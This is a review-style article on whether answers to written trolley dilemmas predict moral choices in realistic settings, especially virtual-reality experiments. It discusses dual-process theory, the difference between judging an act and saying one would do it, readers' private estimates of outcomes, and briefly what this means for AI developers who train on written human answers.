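# Do Moral Judgments Given on Written Vignettes Predict Judgments and Choices in Realistic Settings?

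## What written moral scenarios measure and what it would mean for them to predict

A vignette is a short written description of a situation that researchers give to participants with a question, such as whether an act is acceptable or what they would do. Most of what psychologists know about people's moral views comes from answers to vignettes. Outside the laboratory, people see and hear the others involved, they may have two seconds or two months to decide, and someone, sometimes the person deciding, can get hurt or lose money. Researchers still disagree about how well vignette answers match what people judge and do under those conditions, partly because "match" can mean several things.

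### The trolley cases and why psychologists use them

The best-known vignettes concern a runaway trolley, and philosophers wrote them before psychologists used them. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a tram driver who can steer but cannot stop, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer toward the one. She compared this with the case of a judge who could prevent deadly riots by framing an innocent man, which most of us find appalling, and asked what principle separates the two cases. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the decision to a bystander who can throw a switch. This change matters philosophically because a bystander who does nothing only lets the five die, whereas the driver would be killing them with his own tram.

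Psychologists mostly use two versions of the trolley problem. In *switch*, a trolley is heading for five people, and the participant can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In *footbridge*, the participant stands on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push the stranger off so that his body stops the trolley. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would spare several others. The utilitarian response is to choose or approve the option with less total harm, and the deontological response is to refuse to cause harm actively, even when more harm follows.

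People answer the two versions differently, even though the same numbers of lives are at stake. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected responses from 70,000 people through a website for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in switch and 51% in footbridge, and endorsement was higher for switch in every country. The 51% is probably high, because the participants were volunteers who had found a popular website, and the researchers estimated that a third of them were young, college-educated men.

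Vignettes appeal to researchers mainly because an experimenter can change one detail and hold the rest fixed. Awad and colleagues also used a *loop* version, in which the bystander throws a switch as before but the body of the one person on the side track stops the trolley. Endorsement there averaged 72%, so using someone's death as a means seems to lower approval somewhat even when nobody has to push anyone. A vignette can also go to thousands of people in an afternoon. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022) point out in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* that researchers cannot study acts of physical harm in real settings, so for serious harm there is hardly an alternative. The method spread quickly. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted at least 136 papers in the behavioral sciences from 2000 on that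 discussed trolley problems, 65 of them reporting new experiments.

### Four kinds of response

Researchers ask different questions about the same vignette. Awad and colleagues asked what "the man in blue" in the picture should do. Other experimenters ask "Would you push?" Some researchers separate these two kinds of question. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) pooled experiments on sacrificial dilemmas that asked whether an act was wrong, permissible, appropriate or the like, and excluded those that asked what participants would do or measured what they did.

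Four terms cover the possibilities:

- A *moral judgment* is an answer to whether an act is right or acceptable.
- A *stated choice* is an answer to what one would do oneself, with nothing at stake.
- A *simulated action* is an act in a simulation, such as a virtual-reality scene, a driving simulator or a role-play.
- *Behavior* is what a person does when they believe the consequences are real. The belief is what counts, so an experiment can measure behavior even if the experimenter has secretly arranged that no harm will follow.

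All four can differ in one person. Suppose an accountant reads about an employee who discovers that a colleague he likes has been billing private trips to their firm. She says the employee ought to report it under his own name (moral judgment). Asked what she would do herself, she says she would report it anonymously (stated choice). In a training exercise where an actor plays the colleague, she takes him aside and urges him to pay the money back (simulated action). When she later discovers that a colleague she likes has been doing the same thing at her own firm, she says nothing to anyone for three months (behavior).

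Her responses may have differed without her lying in any of them. When she judged what was right or wrong, she didn't have to consider herself. When she said what she would do, her answer also depended on how she saw herself. In the exercise, she had to find words while facing another person. She risked losing a friend or her job only at work.

Real reporting rates are low enough to make the example plausible. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, 2024) cites a survey at a military base in which 26% of the employees who had observed wrongdoing reported it, and an Australian public-sector survey in which 39% did. These figures don't establish a gap between judgment and behavior, because some of those who stayed silent may have thought that silence was right or that the matter was too small to report. To find a gap, a researcher needs to measure both judgment and behavior for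 the same kind of case, preferably in the same people.

### Three senses of "predict"

Even with both measurements in hand, "vignettes predict behavior" can mean three separate things.

A realistic format here is anything closer to the situation than text, such as video, a driving simulator, virtual reality, or a live event with consequences. *Agreement of averages* means that the share of people giving each response is the same in the written and realistic formats. *Agreement of factors* means that the same features of a case, such as whether someone pushes a person or throws a switch, move responses in the same direction and by similar amounts in both formats. *Agreement of individuals* means that people who lean one way on paper lean the same way in the realistic format.

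The numbers in the following table are invented. In each imaginary study, 100 people respond to the switch and footbridge dilemmas on paper and later face both in a realistic format.

| Imaginary study | Utilitarian responses in switch (paper → realistic) | Utilitarian responses in footbridge (paper → realistic) | Push in the realistic format, among those who chose pushing on paper | Push in the realistic format, among those who refused on paper |
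|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 → 80 | 40 → 40 | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 |
| B | 70 → 50 | 40 → 20 | 18 of 40 | 2 of 60 |
| C | 80 → 60 | 40 → 60 | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 |

The vignettes in study A predict the totals perfectly, since the averages agree and pushing lowers the utilitarian share by 40 points in both formats. But a person's written answer doesn't help predict what that person will do, because 40% of the people who chose pushing on paper go on to push, and so do 40% of those who refused.

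In Study B, the written vignettes give the wrong averages, because the utilitarian share is 20 points lower in the realistic format for both cases. The effect of the factor is unchanged, with a 30-point difference between switch and footbridge in both formats. The ordering of people is also preserved, since nearly everyone who pushes in the realistic format had chosen pushing on paper. A researcher who knew the size of the general shift could correct the averages for it.

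In study C, the overall average is 60% in both formats and individuals are fairly consistent across them, but the difference between pushing and switching appears only in the written format. A theory based on that difference would therefore explain only how people respond to written scenarios.

Researchers often express the link between individual answers as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a response change when a predictor rises by one unit. In study C, the odds of pushing are 36 to 4, or 9, among those who chose pushing on paper, and 24 to 36, or about 0.67, among those who refused. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 13.5. The same calculation for study A gives 1, which means no relation.

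A pattern like study B's already appears between countries when the format is held constant. Awad and colleagues found the same order of switch, loop and footbridge in every country studied, but the level of endorsement varied considerably and was much lower in China and Japan than in the United States. The size of the drop from loop to footbridge also varied, so the agreement of factors was only partial.

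Which sense matters depends on how the answers will be used. Someone forecasting how many drivers will swerve needs the averages. Someone testing a psychological theory mostly needs the factors, and someone using a questionnaire to choose or advise a particular person needs individuals to be consistent across settings. A study's design also limits which sense it can test. If one group reads the dilemma and a different group acts it out, the researcher can compare averages and factors but cannot tell whether individuals are consistent.

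In comparisons of written scenarios with virtual reality, participants typically give a moral judgment on paper and perform an action in virtual reality. Carron and colleagues suggest that different psychological mechanisms may underlie judgment and action. A difference between the results could therefore come from what participants were asked to do, how the scenario was presented, or both.

### Emotion, deliberation and what they lead one to expect

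The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory has guided most of this research. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and colleagues proposed that people treat footbridge differently from switch because the thought of pushing someone to his death stirs more emotion than the thought of hitting a switch. According to the developed theory, quick, automatic emotional reactions against causing harm favor the deontological response, slower, effortful reasoning about outcomes favors the utilitarian one, and a person's answer depends on which is stronger at the time. Stronger emotion should therefore produce more deontological responses. If seeing and hearing a victim is more upsetting than reading about one, people should be less willing to sacrifice that victim in a realistic format than on paper.

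The original evidence came from two brain-scanning experiments, each with nine participants, who judged the actions in 60 dilemmas "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active during "up close and personal" dilemmas such as footbridge. In the second experiment, participants who approved of the harm in these dilemmas took longer to answer than those who disapproved, as one would expect if they had to overcome an emotional reaction.

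Later tests have given less support to the theory's claims about deliberation. Rehren pooled 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, in which experimenters encouraged careful thinking or hindered it with time pressure, memory tasks or fatigue. The effect on judgments was in the predicted direction but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Small studies with contrary results also appeared to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this took the estimate to zero or slightly below. These findings don't bear directly on the theory's claims about emotion, which are the ones that matter for realistic formats.

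The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe answers and are easy to overinterpret. Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, disagree about how much trolley research can teach but agree that ordinary people mostly don't reach these answers by applying a moral theory. For example, people who score high on psychopathic traits accept sacrificial harm more often than others. But when researchers add cases in which the harm does not lead to a better outcome, these people also turn out to care less than others about outcomes. So one participant may endorse pushing a stranger after weighing five lives against one, and another because the act doesn't bother them much. Although they give the same answer, there is no particular reason to expect them to do the same thing when faced with a frightened person.

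### The complaint about realism

Bauman and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on trolley problems. They question the problems' external validity, which is how well a study's results generalize to other situations. They distinguish three kinds of realism. *Experimental realism* is whether participants take the study seriously. *Mundane realism* is whether the events resemble anything in participants' lives. *Psychological realism* is whether the study triggers the same mental processes as the real situation would. They suspect trolley problems are low on all three, and they ran a small demonstration for each.

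In a test of experimental realism, 84 undergraduates read either the switch or the footbridge scenario. About 63% found at least a little humor in footbridge and 33% in switch, although the students also judged pushing the man to be more wrong than diverting the trolley. For mundane realism, 223 online participants rated how realistic several scenarios were on a seven-point scale. Footbridge averaged 3.5 and switch 3.9. An older standard vignette, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife, averaged 4.8, and short scenarios about abortion and gay marriage scored higher than that.

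People usually feel uncomfortable around those who disagree with their strong moral convictions. In the demonstration on psychological realism, this link between conviction and discomfort was missing among the majority of participants, who found the trolley cases unrealistic, but present among the minority who found them more realistic.

Screening out sceptical participants doesn't fully solve the problem either. In two earlier experiments by Greene's group, 5% and 12% of participants said they had been unable to take the scenario seriously, and the researchers dropped them. Doubts about whether the act would have the stated result still affected the remaining participants' choices.

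These results do less to show that vignettes fail to predict than people sometimes assume. Participants in all three demonstrations responded to text and never had to act, so the results give grounds for doubt but don't measure any gap between paper and behavior. Trolley researchers can also use a common defense of artificial experiments, which is that an unrealistic setup can still test whether a mental process exists, even if it can't show how often that process operates in daily life. Bauman and colleagues accept this defense in principle, but only if the setup engages the process in question, and they doubt that trolley problems do.

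They also object to fanciful content rather than to vignettes in general. They want researchers to keep the trade-off but move it to settings such as product safety, layoffs or scarce medical supplies. A vignette about layoffs would avoid most of their criticism, even though participants would still be reading a paragraph with nobody's job at stake.

### The stake for AI developers

Developers of AI systems face the same problem, because much of the human data they use to train and test their models consists of written answers to written situations, while the models increasingly take actions with real effects. The trolley data that Awad and colleagues analyzed came from the Moral Machine, a website whose main purpose was to explore the ethics of self-driving cars. A failure in each of the three senses of agreement would cause a different fault in an AI system. If written answers reflect the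 right factors but give the wrong averages, a system fitted to them will respond to the right features of a situation but intervene too often or too seldom. If the factors differ between formats, the system will give weight to details that hardly matter to people once they are in the situation. If individuals are inconsistent between formats, an assistant that has learned one user's values from a questionnaire may be wrong about that user while being right about the population.

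## How answers change while the dilemma stays on paper

The share of utilitarian responses to a written dilemma depends on whether the researcher asks for a moral judgment or a stated choice, and on how much the text tells readers about the situation. Yet comparisons between vignettes and realistic formats often treat a person's written answer as fixed. Changing the question or the amount of detail does not let participants see a victim or cause any harm, so any resulting shift is a difference between two written answers.

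### Judging an act and saying one would do it

In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), Tassy, Oullier and colleagues gave 240 students a paper questionnaire with 15 moral dilemmas and 9 control questions, such as whether to repair a television or buy a new one for the same price. After each one, the students answered yes or no to "Is it acceptable to…?" and then to "Would you…?" Eight groups of 30 each read a different version of the moral dilemmas. Four versions varied the number of people saved and made the victim a stranger, while the other four varied the victim's relationship to the student and kept the number saved the same.

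On the control questions, 89% of answers favored the sensible option, both when students were asked what was acceptable and when they were asked what they would do. On the moral dilemmas, 43% of judgments were utilitarian, compared with 51% of stated choices. So in at least 8% of cases, a student called the sacrifice unacceptable and then said they would carry it out.

| What varied | Version | Sacrifice is acceptable | Would carry it out |
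|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Parent, sibling or child | 38% | 30% |
| | Cousin, uncle or similar | 42% | 40% |
| | Close friend | 43% | 49% |
| | Stranger | 50% | 58% |
| People saved | Fewer than four | 35% | 47% |
| | Second-smallest number | 45% | 60% |
| | Second-largest number | 45% | 55% |
| | Hundreds or thousands | 50% | 63% |

Each step up in the number of people saved multiplied the odds of a utilitarian response by 1.19 for both judgments and choices. (Tassy and colleagues write in their abstract that the number had no influence, but they report one in their results and discussion.) The victim's relationship to the student affected choices much more than judgments. Each step away from the immediate family multiplied the odds by 1.17 for judgments and 1.49 for choices, or by about 1.6 and 3.3 over the three steps from a close relative to a stranger. Agreement of factors therefore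 held for the number of people saved but not for the victim's relationship to the student, even though the students were reading the same page when they answered both questions.

Tassy and colleagues think people judge as outsiders but choose by picturing themselves in the situation, where losing a brother would be their own loss. This fits the results for relatives, but the results for strangers are harder to explain. Imagining oneself as the killer should be more upsetting than assessing a killing, so the dual-process theory would predict fewer utilitarian choices than judgments. The students instead made more utilitarian choices, which Tassy and colleagues admit seems counterintuitive. They suggest that the thought of saving many people is rewarding, but they didn't measure whether the students felt this.

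The students always gave their judgment first, which might have affected the choice that followed. But in a second study from the same group, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013), half of the 102 participants answered the choice question first, and the order made no difference to either answer. Making the victim a family member cut the odds of a utilitarian choice by about two-thirds but had no detectable effect on judgments. Participants with more of the emotional coldness typical of psychopathy were more willing to choose the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

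Pletti, Lotto and colleagues (2017), in *It's immoral, but I'd do it!*, found the same split in everyday situations as well. They compared 26 people who scored high on a scale of psychopathic traits with 25 who scored low. The high scorers were more willing to sacrifice one person to save others, and more willing to pursue a personal advantage in everyday situations when it would harm someone else. They also said they felt less bad while deciding. Yet the two groups gave similar moral judgments, and they made similar choices in everyday situations where nobody would get hurt. Jenkins (2017), in *Psychopaths show reduced emotional reactivity to harmful acts in everyday moral decisions*, adds that the low scorers were more willing to do something immoral when it was harmless than when it was harmful, whereas the high scorers made no such distinction.

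These are small groups from the two ends of a scale, and a study of 51 people could easily miss a modest difference in judgments. *The Role of Emotion and Intentionality in Moral Dilemma Resolution*, Pletti's doctoral thesis, describes a sacrificial-dilemma study with groups of the same sizes and mentions a 2015 study by Patil as an exception to the pattern. But if the pattern is right, it matters for agreement of individuals, because a questionnaire that asks only what is acceptable would fail to distinguish people who say they would act quite differently, even before anyone tested what they actually do.

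Stated choices are more utilitarian than judgments in some studies and less utilitarian in others, so researchers can't simply correct for which question was asked. In the Covid-19 study by Carron and colleagues, participants used six-point scales to answer both the choice and the judgment question about taking oxygen or antibiotics from one patient to save five. Choices averaged 3.9 and judgments 3.4 in the first experiment, and Tassy's results for strangers went in the same direction. Carron and colleagues then used the same scales in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024), with footbridge and two other dilemmas in which the participant kills a stranger by physical contact or force. In those dilemmas judgments were more utilitarian than choices, averaging 2.6 against 2.3.

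Experiments that Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017 offer a possible explanation. People asked to make a choice were less sensitive to moral norms than people asked for a judgment, but they also had a stronger preference for doing nothing. As *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* points out, in trolley-type dilemmas the utilitarian option always requires action and the deontological option never does. Lower sensitivity to norms should therefore make people more likely to choose the utilitarian option, while reluctance to act should make them less likely to. Reluctance may have the larger effect when the act is a shove, but not when it is a decision about hospital supplies. None of these studies tested that directly.

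### What readers fill in

The 2024 experiment mainly tested how the amount of detail affects answers. Half of the 334 psychology students read the usual short story before each dilemma's two questions. The other half saw only the questions, which already contain the trade-off. The story adds the setting, the claim that pushing is the only way to save the five, and the assurance that it will work.

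The story raised willingness to act by half a point on the six-point scale but did not change judgments. With the story, 32% of students were more utilitarian in their choice than in their judgment, compared with 8% without it. The story did not affect how realistic the students found the dilemmas or the emotions they reported. It made the sacrifice seem somewhat more likely to work and less likely to have a better alternative, and students who believed this were more willing to act.

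That belief accounts for only about 0.08 points of the 0.50-point effect. This figure is uncertain because the students rated the action's plausibility after answering and may have adjusted their ratings to match their answers.

The Covid-19 study gives better evidence because Carron and colleagues manipulated plausibility. In their first experiment, with 140 participants in January 2021, one version described a hospital short of oxygen for patients with a new coronavirus, and the other a hospital short of antibiotics after bacteria had contaminated the town's water. Participants rated the coronavirus version as more realistic, at about 5.4 out of 6 compared with 4.4, but answers to the two versions were similar. This is a fairly weak test of realism, since both versions concerned medical triage, people read them during a pandemic, and even the less realistic one scored well above the middle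 of the scale.

In the second experiment, 320 students read versions of two kinds. In one, the sacrifice was guaranteed to work and every alternative was ruled out. In the other, it might not work and readers could imagine better alternatives. The first kind made students more willing to take the supplies, but again there was no detectable effect on their judgments. Detail can also matter when the decision-maker stands to profit, which FeldmanHall and colleagues studied with money and electric shocks.

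The proposed explanation is that a sparse text makes readers fill in missing facts, and different readers fill in different ones. Readers also revise facts that the text does supply. In the guaranteed version of the hospital dilemma, students read that taking the oxygen or antibiotics was the only solution. When asked how plausible it was that no better alternative existed, they gave an average rating of 3.1 out of 6.

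Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, measured these private estimates in 84 people who read 18 dilemmas. For each dilemma, participants said which option was morally better and then estimated four probabilities:

- that the five survive if the one is killed
- that the one dies if the participant chooses the killing
- that the five die if the participant refuses
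- that the one survives if the participant refuses

Experimenters usually treat it as certain that pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma kills him and saves the five, and that refusing leaves him alive and the five dead. Pushing then leaves five survivors and refusing leaves one. But suppose a reader thinks that pushing has a 30% chance of saving the five and a 90% chance of killing the man. The reader also thinks that if nobody pushes, the man is safe and the trolley has only a 60% chance of killing the five, perhaps because they might hear it coming. The expected number of survivors is then 5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6 with a push and 5 × 0.4 + 1 = 3 without one. This reader refuses to push because they expect refusing to save more lives, but the experimenter records a deontological response.

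The numbers in that example are invented, but Shou and colleagues found that participants' estimates were associated with their moral preferences, to a similar degree in dilemmas like switch and footbridge. This could be because people adjust their estimates to suit their preferences. A second experiment partly addresses this concern by changing only the wording. Participants were less in favor of killing the one when they read that an outcome "will" happen than when they read that its probability was "100%", apparently because many readers take "will" to mean "probably will".

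*Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants. Participants were told explicitly what an action would lead to, but they still substituted their own estimates, which influenced their moral judgments. Greene's group had earlier called this tendency "unconscious realism".

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, found that people assign different probabilities to the outcomes of a switch-like case and a footbridge-like case. It is easier to believe that a lever will divert a trolley than that a human body will stop one. Some of the well-known drop in approval from switch to footbridge may therefore reflect doubts about whether pushing would work. A realistic format that shows the push working could remove those doubts.

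Missing facts may affect moral judgments as well as stated choices, although Carron's two studies suggest they affect only choices. Shou and colleagues asked for a judgment about which option was morally better, and the answers were still related to perceived probabilities. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* also reports earlier findings that implausible options and consequences made judgments more deontological. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that missing facts won't affect answers about acceptability.

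Readers may have to guess at the legal consequences of an act as well as the physical ones. Pletti asked three Italian legal experts whether the acts in a set of sacrificial dilemmas would be prosecutable. Two criminal defense lawyers thought that neither sacrificing the one nor letting the others die would be prosecutable, but a senior prosecutor thought the sacrifice could count as homicide. Participants who wonder whether they would go to prison have to guess, and the experimenter usually never learns what they decided.

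### Separating the question from the format

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review of 29 papers by Pucci and Gagliardi, lists several footbridge experiments that compared judgments in a survey with actions in a headset, so both the question and the format changed. If 50% of the written judgments and 58% of the virtual actions are utilitarian, the format may have contributed nothing, because Tassy and colleagues found the same difference with pen and paper in dilemmas involving strangers.

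A two-by-two design separates the two changes by combining each question with each format. One experiment in the review, by Francis and colleagues in 2016, fills three of the four cells for footbridge:

| | On paper | In the headset |
|---|---|---|
| Is pushing acceptable? | A: 20% said yes | C: not measured |
| Would you push? / Push or refrain | B: 10% said they would | D: 70% pushed |

The usual comparison is D minus A, here a rise of 50 percentage points. It splits into two parts:

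D − A = (B − A) + (D − B)

The first part is the effect of changing the question on paper, and the second is the effect of changing the format while still asking for a choice. Here the parts are −10 and +60 percentage points, so changing the question can't explain the rise and, if anything, made it smaller. The −10 deserves little weight, though, because only 20 people answered on paper, and the difference between 20% and 10% is two people.

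The same total can also be split as (C − A) + (D − C), but this requires a value for C, the empty cell. To get one, an experimenter would run the virtual scene up to the moment of decision, stop it, and ask whether pushing is acceptable. If about 70% said yes, the scene would seem to change people's moral views, and their actions would follow from those views. If only 20% said yes, many people would be pushing a man to his death while thinking it wrong. Cells A, B and D are compatible with both results. A study with an empty cell also cannot detect an interaction, which occurs when the effect of the question differs between formats.

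Even in the full design, B and D don't match exactly, because participants in B predict what they would do, while those in D have to act. Asking another group "Would you push?" inside the stopped scene would separate the effect of seeing the situation from the effect of having to act. Each cell should also have its own participants, because answering one question may affect the next response. The order of the questions made no difference in the second Tassy study, but Capraro and colleagues reported in 2019 that asking people what is morally right before a decision made them behave more generously.

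Researchers also need to control how much information participants get. Participants wearing a headset can see how fast the trolley is moving and whether the workers could jump clear, details that a written vignette usually omits. Researchers could add the same facts to the written version and ask participants in every condition how likely they thought each outcome was. Otherwise, a rise in utilitarian responses might come from extra information that a longer vignette could also have supplied.

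## Trolley dilemmas acted out in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets people act out a sacrifice, instead of answering a question about it, without anyone getting hurt. Participants usually wear a headset showing a computer-generated scene from their own point of view, and act by moving a lever, a joystick or a robotic arm. This counts as simulated action rather than behavior, since participants know that the people on the track are animations.

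In the switch case, the share of people who make the utilitarian choice is about the same in virtual reality as on paper, or somewhat higher. The difference is much larger in the footbridge case. Most people who read it say they would not push the man, but in most experiments more than half of those who face it in a headset push him. Dual-process theory would suggest the opposite, so much of the research has tried to explain the shift.

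### Diverting the trolley

Navarrete and colleagues ran the first large experiment in 2012, with 293 participants. *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations* (Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues, 2014) reports that each participant stood on a platform above a railway line, with a lever in front of them, while a boxcar rolled toward a fork. In one condition, participants had to pull the lever to save five people at the cost of one. In the other, they saved the five by leaving the lever alone. Pucci and Gagliardi report that 90.5% and 88.5% of participants, respectively, made the utilitarian choice. An earlier large survey using written dilemmas had found about 90%.

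The averages were therefore similar. The experiment could have detected a fall, which dual-process theory predicts if the scene is more upsetting than the text, but the average could not have risen much from 90%.

Navarrete and colleagues also measured the skin's electrical conductance, which increases with arousal. More aroused participants were less likely to choose the utilitarian outcome, as dual-process theory predicts. But only about 30 of the 293 participants chose the other outcome, so the correlation depends on a small group.

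Patil and colleagues (2014) had 40 people read switch-like dilemmas that asked whether the sacrifice was appropriate, and also act out the same dilemmas in three-dimensional graphics on an ordinary computer screen. According to *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, the simulation showed the train running over its victims. On average, participants chose the utilitarian option in 76% of the written dilemmas and 95% of the simulated ones.

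This gap was larger among people who read the dilemmas first. Those who began with the simulation tended to give the same answers on paper. A wish to be consistent could explain why they didn't change their answers, but it should also have made the people who read first less likely to change theirs. Acting out a dilemma seems to have influenced later written answers more than reading it influenced later actions.

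Skulmowski and colleagues used a headset to place 66 students in the cab of a virtual trolley traveling at 72 km/h. In the version closest to the classic dilemma, ten people stood on the track ahead and one on a side track. Once the people appeared, the students had 2.5 seconds to press an arrow key. They faced this choice ten times, mixed with ten runs on empty tracks.

They sacrificed the single person in 96% of cases, and 55 of the 66 did so every time. Only one student let the ten die in every trial, and the others who hit the group at least once said they had reacted too late. The experiment had no written condition and set ten lives against one instead of five against one, so it can't isolate an effect of the format. It does show that people make this choice very consistently, even under time pressure.

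### Pushing the man off the footbridge

Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, built the first virtual version of the footbridge dilemma. Each participant wore a headset and stood on the bridge behind a large man, hearing only background noise for 30 seconds. A voice then said that a train was coming. After another 25 seconds, someone too far away to help called out that the participant could push the man onto the track. The participant had ten seconds to push a joystick forward or do nothing. The five people on the track started to shout as the train approached, and the man shouted if he was pushed. The scene continued for five seconds after the collision so that participants saw the result.

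In the first study, 20 students went through this scene and 20 others read the dilemma. The second study repeated the procedure with 60 members of the public. The table also includes two later experiments that used nearly the same scene.

| Sample | Acceptable, on paper | Would do it, on paper | Pushed, in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students, 2016 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 60 members of the public, 2016 | 10% | 10% | 63% |
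| 48 students, 2019 (same people in both formats) | 17% | 13% | 71% |
| 107 volunteers, 2021 | 30% | not asked | 43% |

Random assignment left the groups in the second 2016 study somewhat unbalanced. The people who got the headset scored considerably higher on primary psychopathy (traits such as selfishness and callousness) than those who got the text, at 37.1 against 30.6 on a scale from 16 to 64. These scores didn't predict who pushed or who approved, so the imbalance probably doesn't explain a gap of 53 percentage points.

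Francis, Gummerum and colleagues (2019), in *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, avoided this problem by giving the same 48 students both formats, in varying order. The written dilemma shared features with the footbridge story, such as physical contact with the victim, but was a different story. The students first drank lemonade with a larger dose of vodka, a smaller dose or none. The alcohol made no detectable difference to their moral responses.

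Across the three groups, 34 of the 48 students pushed the man in virtual reality, but only 8 of the 48 called the written sacrifice acceptable and 6 said they would carry it out. At least 26 students must have pushed the man after rejecting a similar sacrifice on paper, so a written refusal was a poor guide to what a student would do in virtual reality. The 8 who approved on paper may still have been more likely to push than the rest, but these totals don't show whether they were.

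Moving a joystick is not much like shoving a man. Greene's group had found that people are less willing to endorse a sacrifice when their own muscles supply the force that harms the victim. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017) therefore added physical resistance in two experiments.

In the first, 20 students held the handle of a robotic arm while they read 15 dilemmas. These included the footbridge case and one in which a soldier can spare a wounded comrade from torture only by stabbing him. Students pushed the handle forward against a simulated soft object to carry out the act, or pulled it back to refuse. They carried out 54% of the sacrifices. Another 20 students, who answered on a keyboard, called 33% acceptable and said they would carry out 41%. It is fairer to compare 54% with 41%, since both figures concern what the student would do, and that difference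 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

The arm also recorded the force and speed of each push. Francis and colleagues multiplied the two to measure power, then adjusted for how hard each student pushed in non-moral tasks. Students with higher primary psychopathy scores were no more likely to push, but they pushed harder when they did (a correlation of 0.51). This measure could distinguish people who choose the same option with different degrees of reluctance. But the study tested several traits in only 20 students, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

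For the second experiment, the team built a model of a large person's back, with a warm silicone surface under clothing. It stood where the man stood in the virtual scene and fell only if pushed hard enough. Of 25 visitors to a public event, 56% pushed it over. This was not significantly different from the 63% who had pushed with a joystick in the 2016 study, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be a drop of 30 points, so the experiment doesn't show that physical force is irrelevant. Still, the share who pushed something that felt like a body was much higher than the 10% who had said on paper that they would push.

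Niforatos and colleagues (2020) compared text with virtual reality in 60 people and found little difference in trolley scenarios, where 77% of responses were utilitarian in text and 82% in virtual reality. They also used a dilemma in which the participant interrogates a terrorist who has hidden bombs that will soon explode. Pucci and Gagliardi report that the format had no significant effect on whether participants used waterboarding or caused the terrorist's death. But participants in virtual reality used physical methods more and psychological methods less, and they were especially vindictive when they learned that the terrorist was planning another attack. If virtual reality makes people more willing to use violence in general, it may be wrong to describe the footbridge results as "more utilitarian".

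*Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* (Terbeck, Charlesford and colleagues, 2021) examined the reasons people gave for their responses to the footbridge dilemma. Sixty participants went through the scene in virtual reality, and 47 read the dilemma and said whether pushing was acceptable. Interviewers then asked everyone the same open questions, and the researchers classified the first reason each person gave.

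The 43% who pushed and the 30% who approved on paper did not differ significantly, but the two groups gave different reasons. Readers more often mentioned abstract principles or consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law. Participants in virtual reality more often mentioned the people on the track or the man on the bridge. Some said they had acted by mistake or on impulse, which no reader said. Participants in virtual reality also reported more anxiety, tension and confusion, while readers more often reported sadness, guilt or no emotion at all.

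Among those who pushed in virtual reality, 27% thought they had made the wrong choice, compared with 3% of those who didn't push. So some pushes seem to have been hasty acts that participants rejected a minute later. But in both formats, most people who chose the utilitarian option gave a utilitarian reason for it. Terbeck and colleagues also let people sign up for either a virtual-reality session or a questionnaire study, and people who volunteer to try a headset may reason differently from those who choose a questionnaire.

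Terbeck is an author of all four papers on the footbridge scene, so evidence from other groups is valuable. Maćkiewicz and colleagues (2023) built a modified version with a woman on the bridge, and 53% of participants pushed her, compared with 18% who chose to do so in the written version. Liu and colleagues (2025) also found more utilitarian responses in virtual reality (36%) than in text (18%) across switch and footbridge dilemmas.

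In virtual reality, as in written dilemmas, people are more willing to divert a trolley than to push someone in front of it, but the difference seems smaller. Kissel and colleagues (2023) sent the two scenes to only 33 people, all of whom owned headsets. Everyone who got the switch case diverted the trolley, and 60% of those who got the footbridge case pushed. Liu and colleagues found much lower shares, with 36% utilitarian responses in switch dilemmas and 17% in footbridge dilemmas when both formats are combined. In the other virtual-reality experiments described so far, roughly 80% to 100% of participants diverted the trolley and 43% to 71% pushed, compared with about 75% to 90% and 10% to 30% in written dilemmas.

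### Higher arousal with more pushing

Dual-process theory predicts fewer utilitarian responses to a virtual scene than to a text if the scene is more upsetting, especially in the footbridge dilemma. In the first 2016 study by Francis and colleagues, heart rate rose by about 5 beats per minute during the virtual footbridge scene and fell slightly while participants read the dilemma. In the second study, it rose by about 6 beats during the scene and 1.5 during reading. The virtual scene therefore appears to have caused a stronger emotional reaction, but many more people pushed, contrary to the prediction.

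Defenders of the theory can reply that heart rate measures excitement of any kind, while the theory concerns a specific alarm at the thought of pushing someone to his death. A pounding heart could just as well come from fear for the five people on the track. Francis and colleagues also took their readings at the start and end of the scene, so the measurements include arousal from seeing somebody die, which came after the decision and can't have caused it.

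Francis and colleagues conclude that the moral content rather than the headset raised heart rate, because heart rate fell when the same participants pushed a virtual object in a control task. But the control task had no approaching train or screaming, either of which could also have raised heart rate. A better control would show the train racing toward an empty track.

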